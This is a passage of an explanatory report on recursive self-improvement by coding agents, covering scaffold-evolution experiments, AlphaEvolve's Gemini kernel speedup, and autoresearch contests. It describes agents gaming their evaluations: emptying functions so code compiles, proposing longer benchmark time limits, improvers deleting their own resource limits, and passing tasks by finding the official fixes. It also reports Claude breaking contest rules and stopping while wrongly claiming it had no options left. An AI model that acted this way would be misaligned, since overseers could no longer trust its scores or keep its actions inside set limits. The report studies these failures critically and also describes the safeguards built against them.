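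According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, no longer writes code by hand. He says that once Claude was writing the code quickly, review became the bottleneck, so Anthropic had Claude instances with different roles review each change before a person approved it. Maintainability and security became the next concerns, and the company now runs automated routines in which Claude repeatedly improves the codebase. These routines are much like Gricha's loop, except that they run inside an organisation with tests, reviewers and users who report faults.

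Cherny says that the reviewing agents catch "pretty much every bug", but the catch rate in Anthropic's retrospective analysis was about a third. The two claims may concern different review systems, and the bugs in the analysis were difficult ones that earlier checks had missed. Still, the analysis is the better guide to what gets through because it started from bugs known to have caused harm.

Claims about how much of its own code an agent has written depend on what the developer counts. Aider, an open-source coding agent, reports the share of new lines of source code in each release that the project's version history attributes to Aider. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged into production that its records attribute to Claude, and it covers the whole company rather than Claude Code alone. The company's leaders have also given estimates of 90% or more, which include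 scripts and experimental code.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for its coding agent Codex, had helped to create itself. This claim is about the development process and does not imply that the model wrote any particular share of the code. Any help with the model's training must have come from earlier versions working on the software and experiments around it.

An agent's share of the lines measures how much of the code it wrote, but doesn't show who decided what to build. Suppose an engineer designs a new feature and writes 100 lines of it, and an agent writes the other 900, for a share of 90%. If a more careful agent had needed only 300 lines for the same feature, its share would have been 75%, although the result would have been better. The share also doesn't show whether the new version of the agent does its job better than the old one.

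### Two repairs inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two more cases in which the goal was to stop something from failing. Both are the company's own accounts, without the code or logs an outsider would need to check them.

The larger one is the set of more than 800 interface fixes from April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. Claude made about 27 fixes a day. The engineer estimated that the work would take a person four years. At about 230 working days a year, that is a little under one fix a day, a believable pace for someone working through other people's bugs.

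But Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without Claude, because people find it slow and struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. So the company gained a repair it would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving four years of an engineer's time. The value of the repair depends on how common the errors were, and Anthropic reports only that they fell a thousandfold. That could mean going from one failure in 1,000 requests to one in a million, which many users would notice, or from one in a million to one in a billion, which hardly anyone would.

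In the second case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster, the group of computers running the jobs. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed that a fix worked. This took about two hours. Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days.

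Anthropic classes this as an open-ended task because the engineer didn't know what the answer would look like. A correct answer was still easy to recognise, since the jobs would stop crashing. By contrast, people may disagree about whether a codebase's quality has improved, even after the work is finished. Roughly one in four sessions on tasks this open-ended ends less well, and Anthropic doesn't describe any of those sessions in similar detail.

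The diagnosis got the training jobs running again, which matters to a company whose progress depends on them. But it did not improve the training code, and the models those jobs produced were no better than they would have been before the upgrade.

### Why some requests succeed, and which ones become known

In the clearest successes, the agents could compare their work with something that already existed. Sumner had a working program and more than a million checks. The Anthropic engineers could count errors or see whether jobs crashed. In a customer story published by Anthropic, a team ported a 20-year-old, 50,000-line Python library to Go in 20 hours, and the old library could serve as the reference. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises users who run Claude in a loop to define "done" and document how to verify it.

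Having an existing program to work from doesn't guarantee success, though. Sumner's agents had one when they emptied functions to make the code compile, and an engineer had to notice the problem. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun and had previously translated another large program by hand. Projects with thorough tests also tend to have experienced engineers, so we can't tell from these cases how much of the success came from the tests alone.

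These accounts also can't show how often such projects succeed, because teams are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned. Suppose 100 teams attempt a large rewrite and 20 succeed. If 10 of the successful teams publish an account, but only 2 of the other 80 do, readers will see 10 successes in 12 reports and might guess a success rate of 83%, when the true rate is 20%. The customer story is a good example, since a company has little reason to publish one about a failed port.

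The Bun rewrite is less open to this objection than most because Sumner discussed it in public while he still expected to throw the code away, so a failure would probably have become known too. But it is only one project, and it used an unreleased model and a budget few teams have.

Benchmarks avoid the selection problem by fixing the tasks in advance and counting the failures. Very few of the migrations in Hong and colleagues' experiment were flawless, but those agents had no engineer to correct their instructions. The Bun port would not have counted as flawless either, because it had 19 regressions. The success rate for large projects with an experienced engineer in charge is still unknown.

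## What happens when a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold in a loop?

On real projects such as Bun, people decided what to change and which changes to keep. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which an agent repeatedly edits its own scaffold and an automatic procedure selects which versions to keep. The model's weights stay frozen, so any improvement has to come from the scaffold.

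Most of these experiments use some version of this loop:

```
archive = [the starting agent and its test score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = pick an agent from the archive
    child  = a copy of the parent, with source code the parent has edited
    if the child does not run: throw it away
    score  = the share of test tasks that the child solves
    add the child and its score to the archive

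return the best agent in the archive
```

The archive protects the search from bad edits, since the next round can start from an older version. Suppose an agent whose scaffold contains the `shorten` function from earlier solves 20 of 50 test tasks. It notices from the records of its failures that `shorten` cut important error messages, and edits the function to keep more of each output. If the child solves 23 tasks, it enters the archive with that score, and a later round may pick it as a parent. The child would then use the better `shorten` while editing its own code, and might notice mistakes in its edits that its parent would have missed, so gains could compound. But the three extra solutions could be luck, or the edit might help only with these 50 tasks.

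### The first experiments, 2023 to 2025

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, using a short program called an improver. The improver prompts a language model for several better versions of a piece of code, scores each one, and returns the best. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well the programs it produced did on a small prediction puzzle. In the puzzle, each string of ten bits is labeled by whether the bits at certain hidden positions contain an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings.

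With GPT-4, the average score across five runs rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The loop therefore helps only when the model is good enough to make useful edits.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied the loop to a full coding agent called SICA. In each round, the best version so far looked through the archive, chose an improvement and made it. Benchmark scores counted for half of a version's rating, and cost and speed made up the rest. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first, it could change a file only by overwriting the whole file, but it soon wrote tools for editing part of a file. In round 9, it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

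SICA's score rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, measured on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The score fell from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so chance alone can move the score by several points. The run cost about $7,000.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), also from 2025, can return to any version in its archive, not just the best one. It is named after a 2003 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. DGM replaces the proof with a benchmark. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that, after trying 80 versions, DGM raised the score of an agent running on o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark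 of 225 exercises in six programming languages. The paper also puts the cost of such a search on SWE-bench at more than $22,000, mostly for testing.

An agent that solves many tasks may still be a poor starting point for further edits, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) picks parents using their descendants' results as well as their own. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks, but its two children solve only 20 and 22. Agent B solves 26, but its children solve 33 and 35. A search based only on each agent's own score would favour A. HGM pools the results, which gives 72 of 150 for A and 94 of 150 for B, so it is more likely to pick B. The choice is partly random, so a branch with few results can still be picked (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine*). Fu and colleagues report a comparison in which all the searches started from an agent that scored 20.0% on Polyglot with a small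 Qwen model. SICA's method reached 25.1%, DGM 27.1% and HGM 30.5%.

### Deciding which edits to keep

Testing takes up most of the time and money in these searches. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, testing one new version on 50 Polyglot exercises cost about $6, while having a language model read the code of two versions and pick the better one cost about 4 cents. Their system, SIFT, compares each new version with up to ten strong earlier ones and tests the most promising versions first.

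SIFT turns wins and losses into a ranking by giving each version a strength. If two versions have strengths a and b, the first should win with probability a/(a + b), so a version with strength 3 should beat a version with strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, then favours strong versions as parents. With o3-mini, it reached 35.1% on Polyglot within 30 rounds, and three more runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%.

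Without the judge, the same search reached 29.8%, slightly less than DGM. The judge in the best run was GPT-5.4, which is stronger than o3-mini, so some of the improvement came from a model outside the loop. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not purely self-judged improvement.

Their experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, shows how misleading a small test can be. The search used 50 of the tasks. The starting agent solved 14 of them, and the highest-scoring version that SIFT found solved 19. A search without the judge also found a version that solved 19. Fu and colleagues then ran the selected versions three times on all 89 tasks:

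| Version | Search tasks solved | Average on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest score, search with judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Highest score, search without judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

The two agents that won on score were no better than the agent they started from. This is likely when the winner is picked by taking the highest of many noisy scores. If 30 identical agents each had an independent 28% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, they would solve 14 on average, but the luckiest would solve about 20. Real agents' scores vary less because they solve some tasks nearly every time and others never, but luck still affects which agent scores highest.

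The judge had found specific faults in SIFT's highest-scoring version. That version's main new feature, which checked the agent's answers, was off by default, so it probably did nothing in a normal run.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, left task testing out of the loop. In their system, ELITE, the model writes seven proposals for fixing weaknesses in the agent's code. The agent builds each proposal in a separate copy of the same parent, and the model reads the results and writes one child that combines the compatible ideas. In one round, one copy reported whether a command had failed but timed out when the command printed a lot of text, while another handled long output but didn't report failures. The combined child returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct error code.

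ELITE keeps a child if it runs and follows certain rules, such as using the tools in the right format. These checks don't measure how well the child solves tasks. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer repairs that span several files, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 60.0% to 85.6% with the checks but ended at 59.4% without them. DGM and HGM, starting from the same agent, reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but each needed about 800 task tests during the search. ELITE took about 5 hours, compared with 43 for DGM and 16 for HGM, although the three searches did different amounts of work in parallel.

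The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps the tests but gets more information out of them. In DGM and HGM, the parent edits its code after reading the record of one failed task. MGM sometimes shows the parent two of its own attempts at different tasks, to help it find a shared weakness. At other times, MGM adds another version's attempt at the same task, so the parent can work out what that version did better. Liu and colleagues tested MGM and HGM with a Qwen model and the same budget of 200 task tests and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot exercises, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and MGM raised it to 93.2%. MGM reached only 74.6% without the comparisons between versions, so these comparisons seem to matter most. But the experiments are expensive, and the researchers say they could repeat few of them.

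### Do the gains carry over to other tasks and models?

A scaffold that has become better at programming should also do better on tasks that played no part in the search. Ren and colleagues tested this by freezing the agents that came out of the SWE-bench Pro experiment and giving them 50 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. These are the averages over three runs of each method:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
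|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks used to guide their searches and almost nothing on other tasks. Ren and colleagues tried a version of ELITE that tested the seven copies on SWE-bench Pro and kept the best one. It scored 91.7% on that benchmark but 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly below the starting agent. Selecting by score seems to favour changes that suit the tasks being scored.

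The contrast was weaker with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, where HGM gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on Polyglot. But Liu and colleagues also found that HGM transferred poorly. After a search on Polyglot, its agent fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while MGM's agent rose to 26.7%. Both groups tested HGM against their own methods, which could bias the comparison, although several people who worked on ELITE had also worked on HGM.

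Scaffolds seem to transfer more easily between models than between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues took scaffolds that had evolved with a Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek scored 45.0% with the starting scaffold, 70.0% with HGM's and 75.0% with MGM's. The same two evolved scaffolds had raised Qwen's score by only 5 and 10 points. But Qwen, which Liu and colleagues regard as the weaker model, had scored 68.3% with the starting scaffold, so that scaffold must have suited DeepSeek badly, and part of DeepSeek's gain may come from removing the mismatch. Fu and colleagues also found that the scaffolds from their searches with o3-mini and Qwen helped two newer GPT models.

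### Broken tasks and scores above 80%

ELITE gained 25.6 points on SWE-bench Pro, 9.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot without using test results from any of the three benchmarks. The gain may be largest on SWE-bench Pro because longer tasks benefit more from better tools. Faults in SWE-bench Pro could also explain the difference.

OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. Ren and colleagues' 60 tasks come from that public set. If 30% of them are broken, an agent that solved all 42 sound tasks and none of the 18 broken ones would score 70%. ELITE scored 85.6%, or about 51 tasks, so it would have passed at least 9 broken ones. HGM scored 88.3%, or 53 tasks, so it would have passed at least 11. These 60 tasks might be unusually sound, but fewer than one in 100 random selections of this size would have few enough broken tasks for an agent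 to score 85.6% without passing any of them.

An agent can pass a broken task with a wrong solution if the tests are too loose. If the tests require something the task description doesn't mention, the agent may still pass by guessing it or finding the original fix. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) found that the names of SWE-bench Pro tasks reveal which change fixed the bug in the original project. Both agents in the study had reached some of the official solutions through web searches or the project's version history.

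The faults affect every agent that takes the same 60 tasks, so they don't explain why one method beats another, but they do make the gain harder to interpret. The starting agent solved 36 tasks. If all of those were sound, only 6 sound tasks remained unsolved, and the other 9 or so new passes must have been on broken tasks. Solving those 6 would be a gain of 10 points, close to the 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. If some of the original 36 were broken, the real improvement could be larger. Until someone checks the 60 tasks one by one, the results on the other two benchmarks are a safer guide to how much ELITE improved the agent.

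This problem doesn't arise for the lower scores on SWE-bench Pro, which an agent could reach by solving only sound tasks. MGM scored 26.7% on another subset of the benchmark, and Razzhigaev and colleagues' agents scored just under 60% on 655 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has problems too, and Razzhigaev and colleagues cite it only as history because it no longer reliably separates the best systems.

Agents that edit their own scaffolds can also raise scores by weakening the test. In some of Fu and colleagues' runs, the model proposed longer time limits or more retries in the program that ran the benchmark. Their system blocks changes to that program, so these edits never counted. Zelikman and colleagues first put the limits on running time and model calls in the improver's own instructions, and later versions of the improver removed them. Anything that decides whether an edit counts as an improvement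 therefore has to be outside the code the agent can change.

### Comparison with scaffolds that people wrote

A self-edited scaffold can outperform the version it started from and still be no better than what a programmer would have written. ELITE's starting agent, like SICA's, could only replace whole files, so some of the early gains may just have come from adding basic tools that established coding agents already had.

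Ren and colleagues also started ELITE from a better, human-written scaffold, mini-swe-agent, and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro (7 more of 60 tasks), from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified (4 more of 50), and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot (3 more of 50). This is the best evidence here that the loop can improve on a scaffold that people had already developed, but it comes from a single run, and the SWE-bench Pro score again exceeds 70%.

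Ouroboros, the agent that Razzhigaev and colleagues built, edits itself during everyday use instead of searching for the best score on a benchmark. Several language models review each change to its core code before the change can take effect. The system records a fingerprint of the change before and after the review, and cancels the update if the two differ. The agent can't raise its own spending limit, and the operator's stop command works outside the code the agent controls.

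One copy, called Hope, had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026, and its model use had cost about $110,600. The agent wrote 94% of the 1,085 changes made to its code in that time, and people wrote the rest. The reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of the agent's attempted changes. One accepted change began when people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice. The agent traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. Another change fixed an error that had made Hope's reviews of its own code fail because they contained too much text.

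These are useful repairs, but the paper doesn't compare an early version of Hope with a late one on the same tasks. Its benchmark results come from related versions with self-editing switched off. On SWE-bench Pro, Ouroboros solved 58.2% of 655 tasks and OpenAI's Codex solved 59.4% with the same model, a difference that chance could easily explain. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, Ouroboros scored 78.2% and Claude Code 78.8%, again with the same model.

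Ouroboros scored 0.230 on CL-Bench, which measures whether an agent learns from a series of related tasks, compared with 0.186 for Claude Code with the same model. Self-editing was off in that experiment, so it tested Ouroboros's memory. Ouroboros also had the highest score on Terminal-Bench, 86.7%, but the runner-up used a different model, so the lead may not be due to the scaffold. Its scaffold seems about as good for coding as those of the leading companies, with an advantage on tasks that depend on memory.

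### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound only if later versions are better at improving agents. To test this directly, researchers could give an early and a late version the same program to improve, with the same model and budget, and compare the results.

Zelikman and colleagues came closest to this test. They compared an improver from the fourth round with the original on five new problems, and the later one produced better programs for all five. The average score rose from 21% to 75% on one logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. The loop had made a better improver of small programs, but as Zelikman and colleagues point out, that doesn't mean the improver had also become better at improving itself.

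HGM's family scores only partly measure this ability. A child may do well because its parent edited the code skilfully, or because the parent's code was already good and the edit changed little. Separating these explanations would require giving different parents the same code to edit.

Without such a test, the size and frequency of the gains provide indirect evidence. If each version were a better improver than the last, one might expect larger or more frequent gains over time. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues traced in detail, the gains became smaller and less frequent. The first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added a net 5 points, and two of those updates lowered the score. Four of the first six rounds produced an accepted update, but only one of the last four did.

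Robeyns and colleagues' results also flatten, though less sharply. The best SWE-bench score rose by 21 points in the first four rounds, by 9 in the next five, and by 6 in the last six. In ELITE's run with Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, the first accepted update added less than 2 points, and the next five added 10. With so few tasks, the exact shape of that curve means little, but the largest gain doesn't always come first.

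Gains did not accelerate in any of these runs, but that doesn't prove that the agents had stopped getting better at improving themselves. The easiest improvements may have run out, or the agents may have come close to the benchmark's maximum score. The underlying model also limits how much a better scaffold can help. When Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on mathematics and science questions, it improved little. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two sets of questions, while the full agent started with an average of 76%. The researchers suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

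In most of these systems, the agent also can't change the search procedure. It can give itself better tools for making the next edit, but a fixed program still picks the parents and decides what counts as success. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) studied one part of the procedure, the guidance on what kind of change to make next. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improved a program for a given task, along with the tools around it. Its own scaffold stayed the same, so this was not strictly self-editing, but each session built on the code from the last.

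The researchers added a short statement of values to the agent's instructions, either to prefer bold changes to small adjustments ("openness") or to favour caution ("conservation"). They ran each version ten times on each of six tasks, with 15 sessions per run. Average results were better with openness than with no added values, and worst with conservation. With scores put on comparable scales, a random openness run would beat a random conservation run about 79% of the time. Openness also led to longer and more complex programs, which got lower average ratings on the two tasks where the researchers rated maintainability. A bolder agent may raise its score now but make later edits harder. The advantage disappeared with Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, which hardly improved from session to session under either set of values. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral had failed in a similar way in the 2023 experiment.

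On one task, the agent could also rewrite its values. It made most of the statements specific to that task and several times their original length. This improved the conservation runs, where the original guidance was poor, but worsened the openness runs, where it was good.

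## Can a model improve the code that trains models?

An agent that rewrites its scaffold still runs on the same frozen weights. If it improves the training code instead, the next training run produces new weights, so it avoids the limit that held back the scaffold experiments. But testing an edit takes much longer. An agent can try a new version of `shorten` in a second, but someone has to train a model to find out whether a new training method is better.

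Some edits to training code make it run faster without changing the calculation. The successor is then cheaper to train but otherwise the same, so checking the code's correctness and timing it are enough to judge the edit. Other edits change the calculation, for instance by using different data or a different rule for adjusting the weights. These can make the successor better, but judging them requires measuring the trained model, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

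### From a faster routine to a cheaper training run

Suppose a training run takes 100 days, 5 of which go to one routine. An agent makes the routine 23% faster, so the routine does 1.23 times as much work per day. The 5 days shrink to 5 / 1.23 = 4.07, and the whole run takes 99.07 days, which is only 0.93% shorter.

If a routine takes up a share p of a training run and becomes s times as fast, the new run takes 1 − p + p/s times as long as the old one. With p = 0.05, even an infinitely fast routine would save only 5 days of a 100-day run.

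If the training run costs $100 million, a 0.93% saving is worth $930,000. The developer could keep the money or use it to train the successor for about one more day, which would hardly change the successor's capabilities.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google has reported a real saving of about this size. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind coding agent that searches for better programs. The agent runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and one of the programs it improved helps train Gemini.

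To use AlphaEvolve, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs that scored well.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks Gemini for an improvement.
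3. Gemini responds with edits, each pairing a piece of the old code with its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluation function on the result.
5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

In AlphaEvolve, a smaller Gemini model proposes many edits quickly, and a larger one proposes fewer but better ones. The system runs easy tests on each new program and moves on to harder ones only if the program does well. Its database keeps a variety of good programs, so a later round can return to an idea that had looked second best. The loop resembles the ones that rewrite scaffolds, except that AlphaEvolve edits a program other than itself.

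The program relevant to Gemini's training chooses settings for a kernel, a low-level routine written for a particular kind of chip. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. A chip's fastest memory can't hold a whole grid, so the kernel cuts the grids into tiles and works through them. The best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and on details of the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing each candidate on Google's AI chips.

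The tile size doesn't affect the underlying calculation, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but couldn't make its results wrong. To guard against a rule that worked only on the examples used in the search, Novikov and colleagues collected grid shapes from real use, searched with half of them and tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By the formula above, the kernel must have taken roughly 5% of that time. Google put the rule into use. The search took days, while earlier rules had taken several months of engineering.

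Here a model did shorten the training of its own line of models. This would become recursive self-improvement only if the time saved led to a better Gemini, and that Gemini made AlphaEvolve better at finding further savings. There is some evidence for the second step, because AlphaEvolve did worse on a mathematical problem when Novikov and colleagues ran it with only a small model instead of the usual combination. But a 1% reduction in training time adds very little capability, and it would take 69 successive reductions of 1% to halve the training time.

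AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It made another kernel 32% faster, but that kernel is used to serve finished models to users, not to train new ones.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described wider use. Google now regularly uses the agent to help design its next generation of AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Klarna probably gained so much more because its code had more room for improvement than a kernel that Google's specialists had already tuned.

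### Anthropic's speed test

The starting code matters even more in the test Anthropic runs on each new model, in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

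If the original program took 100 minutes, Opus 4's version would take 33, the human's 25 and Mythos Preview's less than 2. The starting code and correctness checks stay the same, so the comparison between models is fair. In under a year, Claude went from slightly below a skilled human's result to far above it, though the test doesn't measure what the human could have achieved with another week.

Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real-world training speed-up, since the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training has already removed most of the obvious waste. The test is also small, and *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds training tools, notes that the test runs on ordinary processors rather than the specialised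 chips used for large models. A 52-fold gain on this test is therefore compatible with a 1% gain for Gemini, even if the same agent could produce both.

### Open experiments with the same loop

Other groups have published their number of attempts as well as their successes. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a system called autoresearch, which VentureBeat and Fortune described in March 2026. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a much larger run of the same kind of loop, and the company later compared 18 models. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon worked with a model about 240 times the size of Prime Intellect's.

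| Experiment | Trials | What the agents kept | Gain | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | About 700 | About 20 changes | 11% less training time | Gain held on a larger but still small model |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | About 10,000 | One combined recipe per agent | 2% fewer training steps than the human record | Not tested |
| Prime Intellect, 18 models | 153 runs, each with many experiments | Each model's best recipe | Up to 17% fewer steps than the starting recipe | Not tested |
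| A-Evolve-Training | 4 rounds of 8 agents | A revised recipe | Contest score up from 0.80 to 0.86 | Loop ran on two larger models, with nothing to compare the results with |

In autoresearch, an agent reads the training code, makes one change and trains a small model, typically for five minutes. It then measures the model's error on text left out of the training data. The agent keeps the change if the error has gone down and otherwise restores the old code.

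The agent can keep useless changes by chance. If 680 of the 700 changes did nothing, but each had a 2% chance of looking like an improvement, the agent would keep about 14 of them. Karpathy got better evidence by applying the 20 or so changes together to a larger model. The time to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This confirms that the changes helped as a group, though not that each one did.

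### What 10,000 runs added

Prime Intellect used a public contest in which people train a small language model with 124 million weights. In the version it chose, contestants try to reach a fixed error in as few training steps as possible. They may change little besides the optimizer (the rule that turns the measured error into adjustments of the weights), its settings, and the initial weights. Fewer steps don't always mean a shorter run, because a more complicated optimizer can make each step slower.

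For two weeks in the spring of 2026, Prime Intellect let Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 work on a contest to reduce the number of steps a training recipe needs. The agents used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The contest's reference recipe needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. The agents reached about 3,040 in the first continuation of the run. Human contestants then beat that with 2,990, and in a further run Claude reached 2,930 and Codex 2,950.

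The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining methods, but they took many of the methods from proposals people had posted publicly. One of these became central to Claude's recipe, but Claude learned of it only because its loop had stopped and the restarted version looked at the latest proposals. In one phase, Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

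The agents also needed supervision. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or spent too long on one method. Claude repeatedly said it had run out of options and stopped, and it sat idle for about 22 hours in the first run alone. Both agents tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove the unnecessary parts and readjust some settings, the recipe improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

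The cost of the agents' work can be compared only roughly with the cost of human work. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in this contest costs about $2,500 in human labour. It proposes measuring agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. At an assumed price of $2.50 per H200 hour, Prime Intellect's computing would have cost $35,000, enough to pay for the human labour behind a 14% improvement. The record fell by 9% during the experiment, partly through human contributions. But the $2,500 estimate excludes the computing that human contestants use, and it may not hold for this version of the contest. The figures therefore don't show a clear advantage for either people or agents.

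### The same contest without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that the agents had failed to find new ideas because they focused on other people's proposals. In the follow-up, it cut off their internet access and gave them a starting recipe that needed 3,290 steps. By then, the best result claimed in the public contest was 2,600 steps.

The company also made it harder to set a record by luck. To claim one, an agent had to train the model eight times with fixed random starting conditions, and the average error had to be below the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. A program that the agents couldn't change checked each claim.

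Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the recipe to 2,726 steps after almost nine days. This closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record (564 of 690 steps). Some runs lasted much longer than others, so the results after 24 hours give a fairer comparison. At that point, GPT-5.5 had reached 3,234 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 3,180, and Fable 5 3,010. Prime Intellect started most models at least three times and continued the best attempt, so every model looks somewhat better than it would in a typical run.

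None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models came up with similar ideas, all close to ones in the published literature. The models differed mainly in how they treated evidence. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad result, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea didn't work. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt results individually but improved them when combined.

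Agents have clearly improved at this kind of work. Shi and colleagues at Amazon cite a 2025 evaluation in which agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to the same small model, even with detailed hints. It is less clear how much the new recipes would help a company like Anthropic or Google. Prime Intellect itself is not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would work on larger models or be used in real training.

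### A 30-billion-weight model

The Amazon experiment came closer to what AI companies do. It concerned post-training, the stage in which a developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on selected examples. The model was a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with 30 billion weights, and the agents competed in a public Nvidia contest of logic puzzles.

At this size, an agent can't run hundreds of quick trials. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same training code, which people had checked beforehand. One ran the code unchanged to show how much results varied by chance, and seven tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent then used the results to write instructions for the next round. Every round started from the original code so that the results remained comparable. An earlier design, in which specialised agents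 passed unfinished work to each other like a human team, had failed.

The agents had two measures of success, an internal test and the contest's public leaderboard:

| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents greatly improved the model's results on equation puzzles, its weakest area in the internal test, but the leaderboard score barely moved. In another trial, they gave these puzzles less weight in training, and the internal score for that area fell without a drop in the leaderboard score. The coordinating agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. The final score of 0.86 put the model in eighth place among roughly 4,000 entries. The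 top human entry scored 0.87.

Shi and colleagues regard this change of strategy as more important than the score, because the system revised what it counted as evidence. But people had already instructed the coordinating agent, in its permanent instructions, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and watch the gap between the two measures. Noticing the gap and acting on it was still useful, because an agent that relied only on the internal test would have counted round 3 as its greatest success.

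The researchers also ran the whole experiment only once, and the last gain was a single point on a leaderboard that the agents had used as a guide. They ran the same system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but they had no human results for comparison and claim only that the loop ran to completion. So nobody has shown that agents can match human experts at post-training models of that size.

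### From better code to better research

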